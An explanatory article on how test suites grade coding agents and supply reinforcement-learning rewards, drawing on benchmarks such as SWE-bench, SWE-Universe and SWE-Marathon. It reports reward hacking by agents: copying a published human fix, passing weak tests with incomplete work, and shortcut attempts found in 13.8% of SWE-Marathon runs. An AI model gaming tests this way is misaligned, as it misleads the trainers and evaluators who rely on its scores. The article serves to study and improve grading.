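# Automated test suites as graders for large software projects

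## How a test suite becomes a grade

A test suite is a set of programs that run a piece of software and compare what it does with what its makers expect. Programmers have written test suites for decades, mainly to catch their own mistakes before users do. AI developers now also use them to judge the work of coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase, edit its files and run commands until the task looks finished. The tests can assess the work without a person reading it. A test suite used this way is a grader, meaning anything that turns finished work into a score.

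Grading with test suites has worked well enough for small repairs to shape how companies train their models. It is much less clear whether it still works for a project that would take a person weeks. The first problem is that a single test checks very little.

### Two tests of a shop checkout

Suppose an online shop sells mugs at 20 dollars, and a discount code takes off ten percent. Here are two tests of its checkout in the programming language Python, with all prices in cents:

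```python
def test_discount():                      # unit test
    assert discounted(2000, percent=10) == 1800

def test_checkout():                      # integration test
    shop = Shop(prices={"mug": 2000}, stock={"mug": 3})
    order = shop.checkout({"mug": 2}, code="TENOFF", card=TEST_CARD)
    assert order.charged == 3600
    assert shop.stock["mug"] == 1
```

Each `assert` line states something that must be true, and the test fails if it is false. The first test is a unit test, which runs one small part of the software on its own, in this case the discount function. The second is an integration test, which runs several parts together. It buys two of the three mugs in stock with the discount code, then checks the amount charged and the number of mugs left. If the discount function were correct but the checkout never called it, only the integration test would fail. But when an integration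 test fails, the programmer still has to work out which part broke.

Either test can give the wrong result. A programmer could write a discount function containing only `return 1800`, and the unit test would pass even though the function would be useless for any other price. This is a false pass, in which wrong or incomplete work passes the tests. If another programmer builds a flawless checkout but stores the amount under `order.total` instead of `order.charged`, customers pay the right sum but the integration test fails. This is a false fail, in which correct work fails the tests. Unless the instructions gave the expected name, the programmer had no way of knowing it.

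An agent has to see the test to use the `return 1800` trick, so graders often split the suite into visible tests, which the agent can run while it works, and hidden tests, which it never sees and which decide the final score. Hiding a test makes this sort of false pass harder to produce, but it also makes false fails more likely, because the agent cannot find out that the test requires `order.charged`.

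### From a merged change to a task

Writing tests just to grade an agent is slow, but open-source programmers have already written an enormous number for their own purposes, and most current grading reuses them. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a user reports a bug or asks for a feature in an "issue". A programmer answers with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Careful programmers include tests in the same pull request. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses these tests to grade models. It restores the project to its state before the merge, gives a model the issue, and runs the tests from the human's pull request on the model's change.

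SWE-bench draws its 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from a merged pull request that resolved an issue and changed the test files. The task also had to install without errors, and at least one test had to fail before the human fix and pass after it.

In the shop, say a customer reports that reloading the payment page applies the discount twice, and a maintainer merges a fix along with a new test, `test_code_counts_once`. The procedure in *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a version of the benchmark covering seven programming languages, would run the whole suite three times:

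| Test | Old code | Old code, new tests | New tests and fix | Role in the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `test_checkout` | pass | pass | pass | must keep passing |
| `test_code_counts_once` | absent | fail | pass | must go from fail to pass |

The failure in the middle run shows that the new test can detect the bug. The pass in the last run shows that a solution exists, since the human fix is a reference solution (a known working implementation). The older test is now a regression test, which checks that existing behaviour still works. SWE-bench tasks have a median of 51 additional tests for this purpose. An agent resolves a task only if all the task's tests pass, and there is no partial credit.

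Both kinds of error occur in real tasks. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human change modified, so an agent can break something elsewhere and still pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on passing patches from three tools and found that between 7.2% and 8.4% were wrong. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a case in which a correct fix can fail. A test file imports code that the human fix adds, so the whole test run crashes before the fix. The crash looks like a failure, so the task appears to qualify. An agent that resolves the issue without creating that exact code triggers the same crash and scores zero.

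Human engineers removed such tasks by hand to make SWE-bench Verified, filtering out those with vague issues or overly strict tests, as *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) recounts. Nobody can do this for several hundred thousand training tasks, so *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, automates the construction of tasks instead. It uses an agent that installs each project and writes a short script that reports only success or failure. The agent can switch the project between its broken and fixed states, and it keeps trying until it writes a script that fails on the broken state and succeeds on the fixed one. On a held-out sample of pull requests, these repeated tries raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

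A script could pass this check without running anything, by searching the source files for the text of the fix. It would tell the two states apart perfectly but be worthless as a grader, since an agent's patch might contain the expected lines and still not work. Chen and colleagues therefore have a language model inspect every script and reject the ones that take this shortcut. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the builder, 85% of attempts produced a script that separated the two states, and 78% produced one that also passed the inspection.

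The pipeline started from 33.3 million pull requests made between 2021 and 2025 and ended with 807,693 tasks from 52,960 projects. Some descriptions are ambiguous, and some tests do not match their descriptions. Chen and colleagues built an automated judge to spot bad tasks, and it was right about 79% of the time on examples that humans had labelled.

### From pass or fail to a reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. With a test suite as the grader, one round goes like this:

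1. The model receives the issue and a copy of the old code in a sealed-off environment.
2. It attempts the task several times over, each time from a fresh start. Chen and colleagues allow up to 200 turns of interaction per attempt.
3. A script runs the tests on each finished attempt and records 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. This number is the reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the choices made in rewarded attempts become more likely and those made in the others less likely.

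In one widely used scheme, the size of the push in step 4 depends on the attempt's reward minus the average reward for that task. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a push of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. If all eight fail, or all eight pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Tasks that are far too hard or far too easy therefore waste computing time, so Chen and colleagues filter them out before training. Their reinforcement learning then raised a mid-sized model's score from about 32% to 42% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench.

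A simpler way to use the same scripts is to keep the attempts that pass and train a model to imitate them. Chen and colleagues collected 500,000 such attempts, and training on them raised another model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 50.3% to over 61%.

A wrong patch that passes the tests gets the same +0.75 as a correct one, so training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever produced it. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team describes the opposite error, false fails, which penalize correct behaviour. The team also warns of reward hacking, which means gaining a high score without doing what the score should measure. For instance, an agent might find the original human fix on the internet and copy it. The tests would pass, and training would reinforce searching for the fix.

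Even so, no other kind of agent work has had a training signal this convenient. A test run costs little and needs no expert. Its result is repeatable, except for "flaky" tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Above all, existing software projects already supplied the material for training tasks. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) had 2,438 tasks from 11 projects. Fourteen months later, the dataset in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) had 100,000 tasks from 5,200 projects, and SWE-Universe, published the same month, was eight times as large. Nothing comparable exists for training an agent to negotiate leases or plan a research programme.

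*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey since extended to May 2026, found that 24 of 39 representative models released from February 2025 onwards had been trained with reinforcement learning. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023 resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench. According to the survey, agents built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 resolve 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, which *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists among the newer benchmarks with harder and longer tasks. Larger models and better tools for agents account for some of that rise, and the figures do not show how much came from reinforcement learning.

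### Who needs the grade

Three people may want a grade for the same piece of software, and they can tolerate different mistakes.

The trainer needs a huge number of verdicts and can tolerate some random noise. Errors with a pattern are far more dangerous, because training will reinforce the pattern. The benchmark maker needs far fewer verdicts and can have people read through the tasks, but publishes a ranking, and a handful of false passes may be enough to put the wrong model on top. In the study of supposedly solved issues, running all the developers' tests cut the tools' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points, more than the gap between many adjacent entries on a leaderboard.

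A buyer who must accept or refuse a delivery has only one piece of work to grade and usually no reference solution, since a buyer who had one would not be paying for the software. But the buyer knows what the software is for and can try it out. A false fail leads at most to an argument with the supplier. A false pass is more harmful because the fault may only appear months later, for example when a shop's software charges a customer twice.

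### How long the tasks are now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of how much work an agent can take on. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how many hours a human expert would need, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

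The interval is so wide because the tasks had become almost too easy for the models. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling rate was robust but the horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

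In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress remains exponential on some capabilities, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points to a similar task length. In September, it announced a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

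However, the same company's agents finish only 46% of the tasks its researchers give them that would take a person two to four hours, as The Rundown AI reported in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results vary widely around that average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives a 79% success rate for checking on training runs and a 75% failure rate for complex coding on the software that runs finished models.

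Agents manage some tasks that take days but fail about half of a set that takes an afternoon. Missing context must explain part of this gap, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while a real assignment depends on things that colleagues know but never wrote down. But METR also found that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is scored holistically instead of algorithmically. This finding is more troubling for anyone who grades software, because it means that some of the gap comes from the grader.

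The method would be harder to apply to projects that take weeks, because it was developed for small changes. The average human fix in SWE-bench edits 33 lines, and Chen and colleagues excluded pull requests that changed too many files or lines. The software for a whole shop, unlike a fix to its discount code, rarely arrives as one merged change with the right tests attached, so somebody has to write the tests. The Qwen team doubts that any test suite fixed in advance can cover a long project, because the specification leaves so many details open.

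A project's size alone also makes grading errors more likely. Suppose a suite leaves one requirement in fifty unchecked. That hardly matters for a bug fix with a single requirement, but in a project with 200 requirements about four go unchecked, and an agent can get all four wrong and still receive full marks. Adding tests can close these gaps, but it also makes the suite more likely to reject correct work. If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of rejecting correct work, independently of the others, then a suite of 50 tests that must all pass will reject correct work about 5% of the time, and a suite of 1,000 will do so 63% of the time. Grading weeks-long projects therefore requires many more tests than today's training tasks use, and each test must be much more accurate.

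## Writing tests that stand for weeks of requirements

Whoever grades a weeks-long project has to turn a description of what the software should do into tests. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how to do this. Their benchmark has 20 tasks, each of which they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, or one to ten working weeks. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, in the programming language Rust. Others are to build a C compiler or to clone a product such as Slack. Agents get 2 to 10 hours per task. Eleven contributors wrote the tasks, each with a reference solution and hidden tests.

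### Listing the required behaviours

The mug shop owner's request that "customers can use discount codes" is too broad to test as it stands, so a tester has to split it into specific cases. A valid code takes ten percent off, an expired code changes nothing, and a second code on the same order either adds to the first or replaces it. The owner may never have thought about that last case, but somebody has to decide what should happen before the tester can write the test.

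*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) splits up requirements this way for 17 open-source projects that agents must rebuild from an empty folder. Its requirements documents contain 138 "feature points", each covering normal use, boundary cases and failures. One feature of a parser for TOML, a configuration file format, takes one sentence to describe but needs several tests. The user may supply a function that converts numbers with a decimal point, for instance to avoid rounding errors. The parser must pass those numbers to the function, but not whole numbers. If the function returns a list, the parser must raise a different error from the one it raises for a badly written file.

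A second document, the interface contract, lists the names, arguments and error types that the tests depend on. In the checkout example, the programmer would have read there that the amount must be stored under `order.charged`. The agent can design everything behind that interface as it likes.

Even a complete list of behaviours can be badly balanced. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) had eight models build 12 clones of business applications, and gave each task one difficult capability on which the product depends. For the clone of Shopify, a platform for online shops, this was handling checkout when two customers try to buy the last item at the same time. The models' shops passed 72% of the tests in their best area and 8% of the tests on simultaneous checkout. In 22 of 24 attempts, the shop sold the last item twice. Such a shop can still get a good average score if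 most of the tests cover logging in and filling out forms.

### Where the expected answers come from

A large test suite needs thousands of expected answers, and the easiest way to get them is to reuse the tests that the software's original programmers wrote. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), from a team that includes ByteDance researchers, does this with 104 Python libraries. It gives the agent only a description of each library, then runs the library's own tests on the code the agent writes.

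The old tests call every function by its original name, so annotators used a scanning program to list all the functions and classes in each library, then described them one by one. The resulting documents average about 18,800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Mismatches between the agent's functions and the ones the tests expected were still a common cause of failure. Some of those must have been the agent's carelessness, but an inherited suite penalizes an agent in the same way whether it overlooked an instruction or was never given one.

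If a working program already exists, the grader can use parity tests, which give the same input to the existing program and the new one and compare the outputs. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI reimplements entire programs without access to their source code. One SWE-Marathon task is to write a program that supplies code editors with suggestions and error messages for Java, and it has 68,186 parity tests against an existing tool.

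Whoever writes the tests has to decide how closely the outputs must match. For a port of a tool that draws networks, Desai and colleagues require output files to match byte for byte, which makes sense for files that other programs will read. For a port of a blog, they compare only the structure of the pages and ignore values that change between requests, such as timestamps, which would make even a perfect port fail a byte-for-byte comparison. Requiring a port to match the old program also turns that program's bugs into requirements, unless somebody finds them and removes them from the tests.

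A published standard avoids that problem because it defines correct behaviour independently of any one program. WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers, has official test cases, and the SWE-Marathon task of extending a WebAssembly interpreter uses 31,767 checks. Few products have a published standard or official test cases. The mug shop has neither, so the grader must write new tests, and the expected answers depend on how the grader interprets the requirements.

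New tests can still borrow from existing software. Desai and colleagues test a clone of the payment service Stripe by connecting Stripe's real client library, which shops use to reach the service, to the agent's server. Yang and colleagues never take the expected answers from the software under test. Their test for a signing library computes the correct signature separately and compares it with the library's.

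### A port of Kubernetes and a clone of Mastodon

Two SWE-Marathon tasks show how different the resulting suites can be:

| | Kubernetes port | Clone of the social network Mastodon |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent builds | A Rust version of a system whose reference has about 216,000 lines | A server and website that follow Mastodon's published interface |
| Tests | About 3,600 integration tests | 22 tests, 19 of the server and 3 of the web pages |
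| Check in a browser | None | An AI agent works through ten criteria |
| Condition for passing | At least 3,000 tests pass and none fails | All tests pass and so does the browser check |

A test can be any size, which helps explain the gap between 3,600 tests and 22. The Mastodon tests cover areas such as polls, notifications or privacy between accounts, with roughly one test for each. Smaller tests make it easier to find a fault, but at the earlier error rate of one test in a thousand, a suite of 3,600 would reject 97% of correct ports.

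The browser check matters more than the count. Test programs can check most of what Kubernetes does, because other programs and typed commands operate it, but people use Mastodon by looking at it and clicking. Desai and colleagues therefore add an evaluator agent, a separate AI that uses the finished site as a visitor would. The task's reward is the lower of the test result and the agent's result. In one attempt at the Slack clone, the software passed every server test, but the evaluator agent found that new users could not get past the registration window.

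Chauhan and colleagues found the same split across many more builds. GPT-5.5's clone of HubSpot, a system for managing customers, passed about 85% of the programmed tests but 14% of the browser criteria, because users could not reach the working features through the interface. GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem in some builds, where an action appeared to succeed on the screen but the data behind it was wrong or had not changed, so the browser criteria alone would have overrated the model.

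### How much of a project a suite can hold

The most impressive evidence for test suites is a C compiler. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 agents to work on a shared codebase without actively supervising them. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, and the compiler can build Linux for three families of processors. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

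Because no person was watching the agents, the tests had to keep them on course. *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes*, a summary of Carlini's post, says this works only if the tests are nearly perfect. On this view, the limit on what agents can build unsupervised is the effort people put into the tests, and a team willing to write good tests can leave a very large part of the programming to agents.

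The Qwen team is much less confident. *The Verification Horizon* acknowledges that unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to cheat, but argues that they "cover only a thin layer of intent". People often cannot say everything they want until they see software that gets it wrong. The shop's owner would never think to write "do not send the receipt to the previous customer", but would notice at once if it happened. The team's alternatives also have weaknesses. Expert reviewers understand the intent much better but cannot judge hundreds of thousands of attempts. A language model can judge that many, but it becomes easier to exploit as the model being trained improves.

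The compiler project provides some evidence for the Qwen team's view. *Building a c compiler with a team of parallel claudes* (skybrian, 2026) quotes Carlini as saying that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but still fell short on real projects. Compiling Linux was a much harder test, and nobody had to write it because Linux already existed.

A C compiler is close to the ideal case for a test suite because the language has a published standard, other compilers can supply expected answers, and decades of C programs are available to try it on. Carlini's result is strong evidence that a suite can stand in for the requirements of a huge project when they already exist in a form that a machine can check. It is much weaker evidence for a shop whose requirements are mainly in the owner's head. Most commissioned software is somewhere between the two,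 and the Qwen team's warning applies to whatever is new in it.

### Dividing visible tests from hidden ones

An agent working on a large project needs feedback from tests as it works, just as a human engineer does. Desai and colleagues argue that hiding every test would force them to write over-specific instructions, because the agent would have no other way to find its mistakes. Most of their tasks therefore include visible tests and keep stricter ones for the final score. For the C compiler, the agent can run three suites with more than 780 tests in total, and a fourth suite stays hidden. A few tasks have no visible tests because the instructions define the output precisely enough for the agent to check its own work.

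Yang and colleagues hide all the tests, so their agents have to write their own from the two documents. The documents therefore have to be complete, which takes more care from the task's author. But this approach measures whether the agent can tell for itself that it has finished, which visible tests obscure.

Agents are often bad at checking their own work. In one SWE-Marathon run, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted its compiler as final after it passed 778 of 780 visible tests, and scored zero. In another, the same model's own test loop for the WebAssembly interpreter recorded 34,212 passes and no failures. The loop silently passed cases in which the interpreter should have rejected an invalid program, but the official tests did not. GPT-5.5 reviewed 526 failed runs for Desai and colleagues and found some weakness in the agent's own checking in 524 of them. Because this finding applies to nearly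 every failure, it explains little about any particular one, but it suggests that better local testing could have exposed many of the faults before submission.

### Trying out the tests on known work

Tests are software too, so they need testing before they are used for grading. Desai and colleagues accept a task only if the reference solution passes and an agent that does nothing fails. The second condition is needed because some reasonable-looking tests pass on an empty submission. For example, a test that checks that no customer is charged twice will pass if the shop cannot take payments at all.

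Software can be partly correct, so Yang and colleagues also test each suite on versions that fall between an empty folder and a correct program. They take a working implementation and deliberately break specified behaviours, replace it with a hollow shell, or add a forbidden shortcut. All of these versions must score zero. The reviews found a suite that accepted software that violated an explicit ban on input and output, and a rule about status codes that no test enforced. None of the first 11 tasks needed more than four rounds of repair, and the final inspection by a person took one to two hours per task. That is little time for a benchmark of 17 projects, but it would add up quickly across the hundreds of thousands of tasks in a training set.

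If an evaluator agent contributes to the score, the reference solution needs to pass more than one grading run, because the agent may click through the software differently each time. Chauhan and colleagues require the reference solution to score 100% in three separate runs.

Desai and colleagues also have strong agents attempt each candidate task, typically three times. They read the logs of failed attempts to tell whether the agent lacked skill or the task had a fault, such as an ambiguous instruction or a missing software package. Another agent looks for ways to pass without doing the work. This precaution seems justified, since 13.8% of the benchmark's later runs contained at least one attempted shortcut, although the audit found none that earned a reward.

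Even after all these trials, a correct program might still fail the tests. A passing reference solution proves only that one correct program can pass, and whoever wrote it may share the test writer's unstated assumptions or even be the same person. Independent attempts are better at exposing such assumptions, provided that somebody reads the failures instead of just counting them.

### What the agents scored

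Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of a model and an agent program, such as Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each combination attempted all 20 tasks five times, for a total of 1,300 runs, and no combination passed more than 30%. In the talk *SWE-Marathon*, Desai (2026) put the best result at 26%, for Claude Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex reached 12%.

Newer models do far better on smaller projects. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 15 of the 17 Zero2Repo tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode solved 14. Less than a year earlier, the strongest model in *NL2Repo-Bench* had completed 5 of 104 libraries. The two benchmarks are not directly comparable, and the first 11 Zero2Repo tasks come from famous projects that the models have very likely seen in training. Still, the best agents can now usually rebuild a well-specified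 library from nothing, which was rare before.

Longer sequences of work remain difficult. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) gives agents 69 tasks. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 requests that would take hours apiece, and every request builds on the code the agent has already written. The best of nine frontier models solved 18.5% of the tasks, and 38 tasks were not solved by any model.

Many failures under all-or-nothing scoring are narrow. Of the 121 complete submissions that failed in Zero2Repo, 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests, and one passed 387 of 388. A buyer would see that as nearly finished software, but it gets the same leaderboard score as an empty submission. Chauhan and colleagues instead report the average share of checks passed, and their best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 74%. That average gives credit for partial work, but it isn't comparable to SWE-Marathon's 26% because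 the two figures measure different things.

A near miss may also come from a flaw in the tests. No submission solved the Zero2Repo task on navigation filters, which combine sensor readings to estimate a position, but the best one passed 316 of the 320 tests. The four tests it failed may have caught real mistakes, or they may have required something the documents did not make clear. The score is the same either way, so someone has to read those tests to find out.

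### Tests that require too much

Suppose the instructions for the mug shop say "refuse an order for more mugs than are in stock". Here are two ways to test this, with three mugs on the shelf:

```python
def test_oversell_exact():
    with pytest.raises(SoldOutError, match="Only 3 left"):
        shop.checkout({"mug": 4}, card=TEST_CARD)

def test_oversell_outcome():
    try:
        shop.checkout({"mug": 4}, card=TEST_CARD)
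    except Exception:
        pass
    assert shop.stock["mug"] == 3
    assert bank.charges(TEST_CARD) == []
```

The exact test accepts only one type of error with one particular wording, and the instructions specify neither, so a shop that refuses the order in another way fails. The outcome test accepts any form of refusal, then checks that the mugs are still there and that nobody has charged the card. It would also pass a shop whose checkout crashes on every order, so the suite also needs a test such as `test_checkout`, in which an ordinary order has to succeed. Loosening a test to avoid failing correct code usually requires extra checks like this elsewhere in the suite.

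Overly exact tests are common even in benchmarks that many developers rely on. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reported faulty tests and leaked answers in that benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The company then audited the replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious ones. AI agents that could run the code investigated those, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 of the tasks broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and by their count 249 were broken. The faults were of four kinds:

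- Overly strict tests require details of the implementation that the instructions never mention.
- Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a programmer could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes.
- Misleading instructions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

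Low-coverage tests cause false passes, while the other three faults make correct work fail. They come from normal programming practice, because the tests in a pull request check one particular change, and the people involved have often settled the details in a long discussion that the agent never sees.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since the detailed reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged. The engineers also found low-coverage tests in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found them in 4.1%. An agent that investigates failed attempts can more easily find tests that are too strict, because a test that is too weak produces no failure to investigate.

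The best models' pass rate on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, a model passes about 587 of the 731 tasks, but only 531 are sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. So at least 56 of the passes, and perhaps more than 100, came from broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task because a weak test accepts incomplete work, or because the model guesses an unstated name correctly or remembers it from training. Both high and low scores on such tasks are therefore hard to interpret.

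Hiring five engineers per task is impractical for trainers, so the Qwen team built an AI judge that explores each task's code, runs commands and reads the tests. The judge assesses whether the instructions are clear enough to work from and whether the tests check what the instructions describe. In the worst examples, the instructions were only a few words long or referred to a private Slack discussion, or the tests required the output to reproduce the original programmer's spelling mistakes.

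The judge is good at the first question but noticeably worse at the second, which requires working out what behaviour the tests cover. Its best version received worked examples and the reference solution. Human annotators agreed with 76% of this version's decisions that the tests matched the instructions, so about a quarter of the tasks it approves on this question would still have mismatched tests. It identified 87% of the tasks that the annotators considered well matched.

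Filtering still helped. One of the Qwen team's models scored higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro after reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks than after training without the filter, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's findings about SWE-bench Pro make that gain weaker evidence than it appears, but the Multilingual gain also suggests that filtering helped.

The team also found that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it solved often. A difficult benchmark built by keeping only the tasks that every model fails is therefore likely to contain many faulty ones. Weeks-long projects are especially prone to this problem because they have low pass rates and thousands of tests.

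The most direct remedy is to test only what a user of the software could observe. According to Epoch AI, people write the grading program for each task in the DeepSWE benchmark by hand, and it checks observable behaviour instead of a specific implementation. Yang and colleagues rewrite existing tests so that they no longer depend on internal functions or the original file layout. Lin derives each instruction and its tests from the same source, so the two are less likely to conflict. All three approaches are less convenient than using inherited tests as they are, because somebody has to decide, for every test, whether the instructions ask for what it checks.

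## Finding what the tests miss

Gaps in a test suite are harder to find than overly strict tests, because they don't cause any test to fail. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970 that testing can show that a program has faults, but never that it has none. Even the mug shop accepts more possible orders than anyone could try, so its tests can only check a sample. A grader can at least look for kinds of orders that the sample barely covers.

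### Which lines the tests run

The oldest method is to measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. Suppose delivery from the mug shop costs 5 dollars but is free for orders of 50 dollars or more:

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    fee = 500
    if total > 5000:
        fee = 0
    return fee

def test_free_delivery():
    assert delivery_fee(6000) == 0

def test_paid_delivery():
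    assert delivery_fee(2000) == 500
```

`test_free_delivery` runs all four lines inside the function, so it reaches 100% line coverage. It would still pass if the ordinary fee were 50 cents, because it never tests an order that incurs the fee. Branch coverage is stricter, since it counts the possible outcomes of each decision. The `if` has two outcomes and `test_free_delivery` covers only one, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding `test_paid_delivery` brings it to 100%.

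The function is still wrong. A customer who spends exactly 50 dollars has to pay for delivery, because the programmer wrote `>` where the rule requires `>=`. Neither kind of coverage reveals this, since both record only that the code ran. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 39 benchmarks and evaluation studies, points out that a test can run a changed statement without checking the behaviour it affects. If the two tests above called `delivery_fee` without checking its return value, coverage would still be 100%.

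Coverage also cannot reveal a feature that the agent never built, because it measures only the code that exists. This weakness matters more in large projects. If the owner asked for express delivery and the agent forgot about it, no unexecuted line would show the omission. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that the tests are good, though low coverage is a useful warning. Tests that run a feature can still check too little of it, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

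### Planting faults

Mutation testing measures more directly whether a suite would catch a mistake:

1. Start with a version of the software that passes every test.
2. Use a tool to make many copies, changing one small thing in each, such as a `>=` into a `>`. Each altered copy is a mutant.
3. Run the suite on every mutant.
4. If at least one test fails, count the mutant as killed. If all the tests pass, it has survived.
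5. Examine the survivors to see which tests are missing.

Here is what the two tests above do with five mutants of the corrected function, the one with `>=`:

| Change to the correct function | Order of 60 dollars | Order of 20 dollars | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fee of 500 becomes 501 | pass | fail | killed |
| Free-delivery fee of 0 becomes 1 | fail | pass | killed |
| `>=` becomes `<` | fail | fail | killed |
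| `>=` becomes `>` | pass | pass | survived |
| `>= 5000` becomes `> 4999` | pass | pass | survived |

No test could kill the last mutant. Prices are in whole cents, so "more than 4,999" means the same as "at least 5,000". Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the count:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 3 / (5 − 1) = 75%

The other survivor shows that no test covers an order of exactly 50 dollars. Adding `assert delivery_fee(5000) == 0` raises the score to 100% and would have caught the programmer's original mistake.

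Published scores do not always use the same denominator. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), a replication study, reports a raw score that divides by all the mutants, which would be 60% here. It also reports a normalized score that divides only by the mutants in code that the tests run. A suite that thoroughly checks only a tenth of a program could have a high normalized score and a low raw one.

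Running a whole ten-minute suite on each of 5,000 mutants would take one machine about 35 days. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which applies the method to 165 whole programs, keeps the number of mutants small, with a median of 67 per program alongside 679 reference tests. It first discards any test that fails on the correct program, because a test that failed on everything would otherwise kill every mutant and earn a perfect score. It also runs each suite three times on the correct program and removes tests whose results vary, since a flaky test can kill a mutant by accident.

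### Comparing two implementations

A program can search for missing tests automatically if the software has a second implementation. The program generates an input, runs both implementations on it and compares the results. If two implementations of a shop pass the same suite but charge different amounts for the same order, the suite has no test for that kind of order. This method, called differential testing, is a parity test in which a program generates the inputs.

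Test inputs have to vary in the ways that can expose errors. KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics chips, compares each program with a reference on random data. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that the data varied only in its values, not in its shape or its layout in memory. Programs that would have failed on other shapes passed, and the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Random inputs can also be useless for a particular function. One common function in neural networks turns every negative number into zero, so a test that uses only negative inputs would also pass a program that always returns zero.

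In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the comparison to look for weak tests in SWE-bench. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task and ran them on the human fix and on agents' patches that had already passed. Whenever the results differed, two of the researchers read the tests and patches to decide whether the original suite was at fault. One task required a curve-fitting function in the plotting library Seaborn to handle missing data. The original test left gaps in both columns of data at once. When only one column had a gap, the human fix worked, but one agent's patch stopped with an error.

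In SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 tasks turned out to have too few tests. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed those 26 tasks, and 92 of the patches (15.7%) were wrong. This percentage applies only to passing patches on tasks with known gaps, not to the whole benchmark. The other 474 tasks may also have gaps. The method compares a passing patch with the human fix, so it could not examine tasks that no agent had solved, and it could find only gaps that GPT-4o's tests exposed.

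Yu and colleagues also found errors in the script that reads the test results. When the log entry for a test ran over two lines, the script could mistake a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for the test's name and miss the actual test. Fixing the script exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified. With both corrections, the leading agent's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the runner-up.

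### Writing wrong patches on purpose

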